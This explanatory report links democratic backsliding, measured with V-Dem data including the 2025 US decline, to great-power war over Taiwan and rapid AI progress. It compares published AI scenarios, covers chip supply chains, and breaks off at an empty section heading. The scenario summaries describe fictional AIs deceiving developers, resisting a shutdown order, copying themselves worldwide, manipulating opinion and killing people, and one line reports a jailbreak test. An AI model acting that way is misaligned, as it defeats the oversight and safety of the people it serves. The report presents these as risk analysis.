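# How democratic decline and great-power war could coincide with rapid AI development

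## What the scenarios are about and how democratic decline is measured

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe, with dates, how the technology might develop over the coming years and what might follow. In most of them, politics stays roughly constant: elections take place on schedule, courts and legislatures keep their powers, chips cross borders, and no large war breaks out. A smaller group of scenarios and analyses covers a world in which a major democracy weakens, or two great powers go to war, in the same years that AI becomes very capable.

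### The three elements

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government weakens elections, courts, the press or the legislature, usually gradually and through measures that appear legal. A military coup doesn't count, because the soldiers who carry it out hold no elected office. Hungary is the standard example of backsliding. After winning the 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution and increase its control over the courts and the media, while elections went on as before. Even political scientists who doubt that democracy is declining worldwide, such as Little and Meng in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, accept the Hungarian case.

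In a great-power war, at least two of the world's strongest states fight each other directly. The Second World War is the last undisputed example. Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not qualify, because the Western powers have sent Ukraine weapons but not armies. The American war with Iran that began in 2026 does not qualify either.

The third element is fast progress in AI, which can be measured partly by falling costs. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in less than 18 months. Forecasters usually focus on a more advanced stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AI timeline is a forecast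 of when AI will reach a stated level such as AGI, and is best given as probabilities over dates. Some timelines include an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability rises rapidly because AI does the work of improving AI. All timelines depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

### Six links, and two kinds of war

War could slow AI progress by cutting off chips, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, or speed it up by bringing in state money and urgency. It would probably also lead to securitisation, in which governments treat a technology as a matter of national security and impose secrecy and state control. AI can also make war more likely, because a government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage from AI has a motive for preventive war, a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger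 later.

Democracy and AI also affect each other. A government that no court or legislature can restrain may remove obstacles for AI companies, or it may scare off the foreign researchers and investors they need. The effect depends largely on whether backsliding comes with nationalist governance, which puts national control of industry, trade, borders and technology ahead of open exchange. The two often go together, but a healthy democracy can also vote for tariffs and closed borders. AI, in turn, could make surveillance and propaganda cheap and take over the work of officials, police and soldiers, whose refusal to cooperate has often limited what rulers can do.

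War and democratic decline can each contribute to the other. Governments at war impose censorship, detain people and postpone elections, although these effects need not last. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and then voted out its wartime prime minister. A leader with little to fear from voters, the press or a legislature may find it easier to start a war, and may be told less of the truth about the likely losses.

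Any argument about war and AI has to separate a war that AI causes from one that happens first for other reasons. Suppose China attacks Taiwan in 2028. If Beijing acts over sovereignty, on a timetable unrelated to AI, the war is an outside shock, which changes the pace of AI but isn't caused by it. AI has caused the war if Beijing attacks because it fears that American AI will soon make Taiwan permanently impossible to take. The chip factories stop in both cases, but the two wars affect a forecast differently. An outside shock is about as likely whether AI advances quickly or not at all, so a forecaster can estimate its probability separately and then give two conditional forecasts, one assuming war and one assuming peace. A war that AI causes becomes more likely as AI improves, so it would tend to arrive just when AGI is near, and faster progress would carry a higher risk of being interrupted.

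Real cases will mix outside shocks with the effects of AI development. Taiwan, for example, matters partly because of its chip factories. A rough test of whether a war is an outside shock is whether it would have begun at about the same time if AI had not advanced. By the same test, the recent weakening of American democracy looks like an outside shock, because researchers attribute it to a party, a president and a compliant Congress.

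### How V-Dem turns judgements into scores

The largest dataset on democracy comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts and covers over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026).

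V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions rather than how democratic a country is overall. For example, it asks how hard the government tries to censor the media or whether the legislature investigates the executive, and it defines each step of the answer scale in words. Usually five to ten experts answer each question for a given country and year. They often disagree, typically by 20% to 25% of the scale, according to Little and Meng. A statistical model combines their answers. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model allows for some experts being stricter than others, gives less weight to those who diverge from the rest, and attaches a range of uncertainty to every score.

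The scores feed two main indices, both running from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem adds the components to get one score, multiplies them to get another, and averages the two. A country with flawless voting but no free press gets a multiplied score close to zero. The Liberal Democracy Index, the one usually quoted in headlines, combines the electoral index with measures of the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

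From the same data V-Dem sorts countries into four regime classes:

- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness for the result to be open.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of speech and association.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties.

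V-Dem uses a separate test for change over time. It calls a country autocratising when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1 over several years. A dictatorship that becomes harsher can also meet this test, so autocratisation is a broader term than backsliding.

### The 2026 findings

By V-Dem's count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Forty-four countries were autocratising and 18 were democratising. The most countries autocratising at once was 50, in 2021. According to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* (2026), 28 of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies.

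The most striking change is in the United States, whose score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. In a single year the country fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries and lost the "liberal democracy" classification it had held for more than 50 years. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five after military coups and Tunisia after its president seized extra powers. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder, says in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) that a comparable decline took about four years in Hungary and about ten in Turkey and India.

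Most of the US decline comes from a few components. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in over a century. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, while the score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues attribute the drop in legislative constraints to a Congress that passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all minor, while President Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders and his administration cancelled spending that Congress had approved.

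Two details qualify this finding. V-Dem classifies the United States as an electoral democracy that could still belong in the category above, liberal democracy. V-Dem also re-scores election quality only in election years, so the 2025 figure uses its rating of the 2024 election, which it considers free and fair.

### Does expert judgement exaggerate the decline?

If experts everywhere have become gloomier, the index will fall even where nothing has changed. Little and Meng (2024) therefore looked for decline in measures that require less judgement. They found that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, that winners' vote shares have if anything shrunk, and that leaders evade term limits no more often than before. They also found more journalists in jail but fewer killed. They allow that rulers may have moved to subtler methods that these measures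 miss, but they put the burden of proof on those who say so. They also criticise V-Dem's model, which assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, a later analysis of observable indicators, likewise finds no change or at most a modest decline.

V-Dem's researchers replied that general pessimism among experts should have lowered scores for nearly every country and indicator, which has not happened. Knutsen and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries fell clearly on the electoral index, 11 rose, and more than 100 showed no significant change. Experts can also revise their old scores, but fewer than 1.4% did so on any variable from 2019 on, and their revisions did not systematically lower countries' scores. The researchers also argue that counts of blatant abuse become a worse guide over time, because rulers who know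 that observers watch for stuffed ballot boxes will put pressure on broadcasters and judges instead. They concede that if all the experts on a country become stricter together, the model probably cannot correct for it.

An experiment has since tested part of the objection. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before they rated the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (steep decline) to 1 (steep improvement), their average rating was 0.31, against 0.35 for the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce. The same question did make experts gloomier about local restaurants. The result counts against the idea that thinking about the world immediately lowers experts' ratings of their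 own country's democracy, but it can't rule out a slower effect, because a single survey question is a weak stand-in for years of alarming news.

In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say that some of its conclusions about the global picture are overstated. They object to weighting countries by population, which lets India and the United States drive the trend, and to boundaries between regime categories that they consider arbitrary. With each country counted equally, the world average on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. That year, 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change.

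None of this gives much reason to doubt the fall in the American score. The same four researchers call it "the big story", and Little and Meng's rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, says that their argument is about world averages, not the coding of any single country. A narrower worry is that V-Dem's experts are typically scholars and American academics lean towards the Democratic Party. The model is worst at handling a bias that all of a country's coders share. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* offers some reassurance, since it finds that scholars who have coded for V-Dem are no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts in the same surveys, but this comparison can't rule out a bias common to all the experts. The size of the American fall is therefore less certain than its direction, which the public record of dismissals, court cases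 and unspent funds separately supports.

### The administration's account

The Trump administration says much of the same conduct returns power to the voters. Its legal argument is the unitary executive theory, which holds that the constitution gives all executive power to the president. On this view, an agency head whom the president cannot dismiss is not accountable to anyone the public elected. Trump made this case against independent regulators in a February 2025 order, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies". In another order, signed on his first day back in office, he accused the previous administration of pressing social media companies to censor Americans. In a third, he presented proof of citizenship for voters as a protection for honest elections. Trump has gone further than his lawyers, writing that "He who saves his country does not violate any law."

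The two sides disagree mainly about what democracy requires, and less about what happened. V-Dem counts weaker checks on a president as a loss for democracy even if voters chose him to weaken them, whereas the administration treats the election as the main source of legitimacy. A defender of the administration could fairly describe some items on V-Dem's list, such as the end of federal diversity programmes, as policy choices. Refusals to follow court orders, which the report also alleges, are harder to describe that way. The Supreme Court has partly sided with each camp, widening the president's control over spending but ruling against his tariffs.

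### The midterm elections of November 2026

V-Dem's data stop at the end of 2025, before the first national test of whether elections would stay free under this government. There was reason for concern because the Justice Department had sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records, and the FBI had searched an election warehouse in Georgia. Florida's Republican legislature had also redrawn the state's districts to its own advantage, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

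The president's party still lost heavily. By early December Democrats held 260 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, with two runoffs to come in Louisiana, and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Asharq Al-Awsat, *الديمقراطيون يتوّجون مكاسبهم بالمقعد الـ260 في مجلس النواب*). No party had won so many House seats since 1990. Some losers conceded very close races, including two Republican incumbents who lost by about 330 and 280 votes (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). On election night Trump said he would accept the results (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). But days later he publicly asked whether the vote had been "honest", without giving specific evidence, while state and local officials described mostly problem-free voting (The News International, *'Not Honest': Trump questions 2026 midterm integrity*, 2026).

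Little and Meng prefer to measure democracy by whether incumbents lose, and American democracy passed that test. The result is weaker evidence about the liberal half of the index. From January 2027 the new Congress can investigate the administration, withhold money and reject nominees, which bears directly on the component that fell furthest. It lacks the two-thirds majorities needed to override the president's veto, which are 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Nord and colleagues find that about 70% of recent episodes of autocratisation have reversed, often around the first electoral cycle, but recovery can be slow. Poland changed its government in 2023 and in 2025 still scored below its level of ten years earlier, and the US president stays in office until January 2029. The war with Iran, which AP lists among the voters' main grievances, helped strengthen a check on the leader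 who was fighting it. This complicates the usual claim about war and democracy.

### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

The new Congress will sit until January 2029, and some forecasters expect the decisive years of AI to fall within its term. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects come. If the first view is right, the governments now in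 office in Washington and Beijing will probably have to deal with an intelligence explosion. If the second is right, there is time for several more elections, and possibly a war, before AI has its full effect.

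## What published scenarios say about war and political crisis

In most published scenarios that combine advanced AI with a war or near-war, the conflict is over AI and the most likely battlefield is Taiwan. Domestic politics gets much less attention. The scenarios usually assume that the United States will keep roughly the institutions it had when they were written, and few describe what would happen if those institutions failed.

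### China acts because it is behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. By mid-2026 in the story, American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI laboratories, and some Communist Party members suggest blockading or invading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The US president responds with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

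In AI 2027, the pressure peaks in August 2027, when AI is doing most AI research. OpenBrain's systems make its research 25 times faster, compared with 10 times at China's DeepCent, so Chinese leaders expect the gap to widen. Hawks in Beijing again urge action against Taiwan. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, and Chinese proposals for an arms control treaty make no progress in Washington.

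Neither attack takes place. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a committee of officials and company executives must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China. The AI uses the same rivalry to justify ever wider deployment, then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers. They build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every intellectual task) that obeys the committee and makes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned AI. In both endings, war matters mainly as a threat that makes slowing down look dangerous.

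In *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a similar build-up ends in fighting. The work presents five scenarios, each with two endings, and was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In the scenario "Arms Race", US intelligence finds signs by 2026 that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029. The president starts a secret project with the three leading American AI companies. China pools its own companies' resources and steals American models. By early 2028 the two countries are attacking the power supply of each other's data centres. Projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and Chinese leaders fear that this AI could disable their nuclear weapons. In July 2028 China's president proposes a joint pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because neither side could check that the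 other was complying.

A month later the story splits. In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan, and largely automated command systems on both sides retaliate within seconds. Explosions destroy the island's main chip plants. China then hits several data centres in the United States. The branch ends with the United States warning that it will treat another such strike as the start of a nuclear war. In "Multipolar World", China blockades the island and threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes. Foreign auditors move into data centres but can't easily tell ordinary commercial use from forbidden training, so governments restrict commercial AI as well.

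AI is only part of the cause of this war, because China already had a date in mind and fear of American AI brings it forward by about a year. The influence of AI is clearer in another scenario in the set, "The Plateau", where AI progress stalls and both governments conclude that the technology will not give either of them a decisive military edge. Talk of an arms race fades and nobody attacks Taiwan, although China's claim to the island has not changed.

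### When the United States falls behind, or AI stirs up the conflict

romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, has the two countries change places. The author, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote the story over three Sundays as a rough best guess. In it, AI takes over all coding at AI companies in January 2033. If progress from there is fast, an American company builds a superintelligence within months and eventually loses control of it, with no war along the way.

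If progress is slow, China takes the lead in 2034 because it has cheaper chips and far more robots. The United States expects to lose and begins to sabotage Chinese AI companies more openly. China discovers the attacks, uses its spies to retaliate and blockades Taiwan. By then much chip production has moved to American soil, so the blockade cuts the flow of new AI chips to the United States by only 40%. In 2035 American drones smuggled into China attack data centres there, but China still completes a superintelligence, which builds defences against nuclear missiles. The United States surrenders. romeo warns against reading this as a prediction that China is better at controlling AI. Slow progress both favours the country with more factories and people and gives researchers more time to work on control.

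*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of *AI 2027* on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives AI systems a part in starting the conflict. Its main new assumptions are that three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and that OpenBrain's misaligned system resists when the president orders it shut down. The system copies itself around the world, offers help to governments that fear American dominance, and uses fake accounts to inflame opinion against the United States. On 4 December 2027, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

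The United States limits its retaliation to Iran's drone forces. It then signs a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. The misaligned AI systems had encouraged the crisis because frightened leaders were giving them more control over weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of the original scenario, comments that this ending feels slightly too optimistic and that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the treaty seriously because similar events often occur in his team's tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies.

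These scenarios share the same reasoning. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until no other country can resist it. A rival that sees this coming has a motive for preventive war. If the rival holds back, the leader either comes to dominate the world or loses control of its AI. Smaller countries can only side with one of the great powers and hope that it wins and treats them well. This reasoning holds only if progress continues until AI can automate research, AI outweighs everything else that decides wars and alliances, and the rival can see how far ahead the leader is.

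### Wars that begin for other reasons

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a short forum post written during the war over Iran, describes a scenario in which the wars over Ukraine and Iran continue and a third breaks out over Taiwan. Xi Jinping has told China's armed forces to be able to win a war for the island by 2027, and a long war over Iran would give them an opening, since the United States has already moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. The author adds that being ready by 2027 is different from planning to attack that year. Donald Trump might also accept dividing the world into spheres of influence, although Taiwan's chips make it hard to imagine him giving up the island.

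The scenario then raises the question of whether China could lead the world in AI by 2030 or sooner if it took Taiwan and economic warfare burst the American AI boom. It doesn't explain how the boom would collapse. One commenter doubts that China would benefit, because the end of trade between China and the United States and attacks on power grids would delay AI in both countries. Another expects the loss of Taiwan's chips to leave the two sides with about equal compute. Neither would then have enough of a lead to take time to make its systems safe.

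In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China also invades Taiwan, as it had always planned, but does so in late 2026, a year or two earlier than intended. American politicians stay out of the war, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands, which ends China's hope of a quick lead in compute. In reality, China had not invaded by early December 2026.

### The scenarios compared

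*2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes two futures, neither of which includes a war. In one, the United States leads China in AI by 12 to 24 months, and in the other by only a few months.

| Scenario | What starts the crisis | Timing relative to AI | US government | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China lacks compute and considers attacking Taiwan | 2026–27, as AI takes over AI research | Elected president, active Congress | No US–China war. AI kills everyone, or a committee controls superintelligence |
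| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI systems inflame rivalries and Iran hits a data centre | December 2027, after AI surpasses human AI researchers | Elected president, active Congress | Treaty and a temporary shutdown of most AI compute |
| romeo, slow branch | The US sabotages Chinese AI and China blockades Taiwan | 2034–35, shortly before superintelligence | JD Vance, who wins in 2028 and 2032 | The US surrenders |
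| Özcan and colleagues, "Arms Race" | China fears a permanent American advantage | Mid-2028, shortly before the US expects superhuman AI | Unnamed president with a secret AI project | Unresolved war, or a nuclear standoff and a truce |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | Wars over Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan join up | About 2027, with no link to an AI milestone | Trump | The American AI boom collapses and China leads by 2030 |
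| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China brings forward a planned invasion of Taiwan | Late 2026, before AGI | Leaders who want to avoid a war | TSMC's factory is destroyed |
| Anthropic | No war. The US and China compete over AI | 2028, as AI transforms the economy | Trump administration | A long American lead, or near-equality with China |

In the two scenarios with a planned or opportunistic attack on Taiwan, war is mainly a shock from outside AI development. The risk of war rises as AI improves in the other war scenarios.

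The scenarios differ less in how they portray politics inside the United States. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and the opposition calls for a halt to AI. In romeo's story, AI is the main issue of the 2032 election, with unemployment at 10%. Vance wins by making it harder for companies to replace workers with AI, beating a Democrat who wants a basic income. Özcan and colleagues' scenario does not follow the electoral calendar. It has a "newly inaugurated" US president in July 2031, a year and a half before the next inauguration is due.

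The neglect is partly deliberate. romeo advises other scenario writers to think mostly about companies when they write about the United States, and only a little about the government and the public. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* holds most assumptions fixed so that readers can see what each change does. This is a reasonable way to study how AI systems behave, but it does not show how a weakened Congress or a captured court would affect the story.

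The clearest exception is "Silicon Blackmail", another of the endings by Özcan and colleagues. Three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, and they threaten to withdraw their services from the European Union and from US states that try to regulate them. Elections continue and civil liberties largely survive, but legislators stop proposing laws that the companies would resist. This differs from democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens democracy. In "Loss of Control", from the same set, AI systems assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in 2032. Their replacements, some chosen in emergency elections, all push for the robot factories that the AI systems seek.

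In both endings, AI causes the political breakdown. There is little about the opposite order, in which an elected government first weakens the institutions that check it and then has to manage very powerful AI. That order is worth its own scenario because V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy.

### The argument that democracies must lead

Anthropic argues that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and that those countries should be democracies. Its main reason is that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could remove that need. China already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, and it exports such technology to other autocracies.

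The military argument is that even a short lead in AI could matter, because a government can put a new model to use within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure.

Anthropic also expects a close contest to make AI less safe, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

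Anthropic's proposed remedy is to widen the gap in compute between the US and China. According to an analysis it cites, China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three and to promote exports of American AI. It expects this to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it thinks talks with China about safety would go better with that lead. These policies would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't refute its argument.

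Other scenarios give mixed support to the claim about safety. In *AI 2027* the American lead is only two months, and OpenBrain's executives cite this as their reason not to shut down a suspect system. A lead of a year or more would weaken that excuse. But in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* the companies that OpenBrain fears most are American, and a lead over China would not slow a race among American firms.

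Anthropic and "Arms Race" disagree more sharply about war. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, whereas in "Arms Race" the growing advantage and tighter export controls push China to invade. China's response would depend largely on whether its leaders saw second place as a setback or a permanent defeat. Anthropic says that the contest has no finish line, which should make second place easier to accept. But it also says that a lead in compute reinforces itself and becomes a durable lead in AI, and Chinese leaders who believed that would have more reason to risk war.

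### If the leading democracy is weakening

The case for democratic leadership assumes that the leading democracy will remain a democracy. Anthropic's point about AI replacing human enforcers applies to any government, including one led by a president who has escaped the control of Congress and the courts. In Anthropic's preferred future all the leading laboratories are American, so leadership by "democracies" would in practice put one government closest to the best systems. Allies may have little influence over that government. In *AI 2027* even Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing about OpenBrain's strongest models, because the company has promised to share only the models it releases. A long American lead would also remove the foreign rivals that might otherwise restrain a US government that misused its power.

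Anthropic lists resilience, which it defines as sustaining political stability through the economic transition, as one of four fronts in the competition. It then sets resilience aside to concentrate on the quality of models, their adoption at home and their spread abroad. Political stability would not guarantee democracy, since a dictatorship can also be stable.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the choice is between two actual countries. The United States still holds elections that the ruling party can lose, as it did in November 2026, while China has no competitive elections for national leaders. If one of them has to be ahead, this is a strong reason to prefer the United States. It is a weaker reason to want the largest possible lead, and it does not support letting the president use AI without oversight.

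Federalism also offers some protection. American states run elections, pass their own laws and can sue the federal government, and nearly half of them have resisted the Justice Department's demands for voter records. But the states do not control the armed forces or the government's classified data centres. "Silicon Blackmail" describes how companies could divide the states by expanding in those with loose rules and cutting services in those with strict ones.

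The courts have weakened less than Congress and have already ruled against the president's tariffs, so they could stop some abuses of AI. But someone has to bring a case, and the courts usually take months or years to decide it. In the faster ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only nine months after the first superhuman coder, and much of the work is secret.

The main reason for hope is that democratic decline can be reversed. Most recent episodes have turned around, and American voters have just corrected course in an election, which Chinese citizens cannot do. But Anthropic wants the lead in AI in place by 2028, before the current president leaves office in January 2029. Past recoveries also took place in countries whose rulers still needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI allowed a coup with few human helpers, the historical rate of recovery would be a poor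 guide.

The replies support some policies better than others. The case for keeping advanced chips from China depends mainly on what the Chinese government would do with them, and only a little on the condition of American institutions. The case for giving the US executive early access to the strongest systems depends heavily on whether Congress, courts and states can oversee how it uses them. Anthropic's recommendations deal with chips, distillation and exports, so they would help create a large American lead without settling who controls how that lead is used at home.

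### How probable is a detailed story?

Adding an event to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

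The objection applies strongly to *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*. Its full outcome requires the war over Iran to drag on, China to attack Taiwan, the attack to succeed, the American AI boom to collapse, and China's AI industry to come through the war in good shape. Even if each of these five steps had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%.

Scenario authors mostly accept that adding detail makes a story less likely, and claim only that theirs is the most likely story at its level of detail. Early in the work on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland held a scenario-writing workshop, and romeo, who took part, reprints the instructions. Each participant had to imagine a critic who complains of too many unjustified assumptions, and ask that critic for a change that would make the story more likely without simply removing detail.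 If the critic can't suggest one, the scenario has done its job. A story can pass this test and still be very improbable, just as even the most likely hand in a card game is rarely dealt.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they depict one of many possible futures. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They argue that writing out the whole story exposes questions a general forecast would miss, and that concrete predictions let readers check later who was right. They also point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips. That is a real success for a political forecast, although one author's earlier work is a small sample.

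*The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the five scenarios, instead aims to help officials test a policy against several futures and see where it fails. The scenarios were chosen for variety as well as plausibility, and an improbable one can still be useful for such a test. The number of endings that include a war therefore doesn't indicate how likely war is.

Agreement between scenarios is also weak evidence. Four scenarios that describe the same path to war are not four independent forecasts, because their authors have influenced one another. romeo worked on *AI 2027*, and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* acknowledges help from both Kokotajlo and Daan Juijn, a co-author of the Centre's scenarios. "Arms Race" appeared three months after *AI 2027* and shares several details with it. In both, China gathers its researchers at a new site beside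 a giant power station, waits for a better American model before stealing one, and carries out the theft in 2027.

The same arithmetic applies to scenarios in which peace and political stability hold. These scenarios also depend on several conditions, such as no blockade of Taiwan, no major war elsewhere and no breakdown of government in Washington, but they seldom list them as assumptions. As an illustration, if the chance of a war that stops the chip supply were 3% a year, the chance of at least one such war over the seven years from 2027 to 2033 would be about 19%. A forecast that assumed peace throughout would leave out that risk.

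## How a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips

During a war over Taiwan, existing AI chips would keep working as long as nobody attacked their data centres, but the supply of new ones would fall because most of them pass through Taiwan. In 2026 the industry was on course to add more compute than the world owned at the start of the year. Companies growing this fast would feel a cut in new supply within months.

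### From design to data centre

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia sells the most, and Google, AMD and Amazon also design them. None of the four owns a chip factory, or fab. They hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs, and for advanced AI chips that is almost always TSMC.

Machines in a fab print circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer, which is later cut into pieces called dies. The logic die does the calculating. Each generation of the process has a label in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication. TSMC depends on foreign suppliers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that speciality chemicals come from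 Japan.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production vary with the year and what counts as advanced. Bloomberg Economics puts it at 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on 2024 capacity (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). The think tank ITIF (2025) puts it at 92% for the most complex ones. The higher figure is the better guide for AI because the big AI chip designers all use TSMC.

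A logic die also needs memory that supplies data fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and some from the American company Micron. A plant then joins the logic dies and the memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections, a step called packaging. TSMC does this in Taiwan, using a method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

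Server makers then build the packaged chips into racks for data centres, and many of these firms are Taiwanese too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

| Step | Main location | Dependence on Taiwan | Prospects outside Taiwan by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Low | Already outside |
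| Machines and chemicals | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Low | Already outside |
| Logic dies | Taiwan | Very high | Arizona makes 4 nm chips now, with 3 nm due in late 2027 and 2 nm by the end of the decade |
| Memory | South Korea | Low, but close to any fighting | Already outside |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Very high | Arizona plants due in early 2028 and before 2029 |
| Servers | Taiwanese firms, partly in plants abroad | High | Easier to move than chipmaking |

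Packaging is a tighter limit than the fabs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and PCs. In an emergency, governments could order the surviving fabs to make AI chips instead of phone chips, but they could not do the same with packaging or HBM because AI chips already use nearly all of both.

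Packaging also happens late, about eight weeks before a chip ships, while fabrication happens about sixteen weeks before. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore trap dies made in America. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, describes how Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went to Phoenix to celebrate Nvidia's first AI chip wafer from TSMC's Arizona fab. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

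### What Arizona can replace, and when

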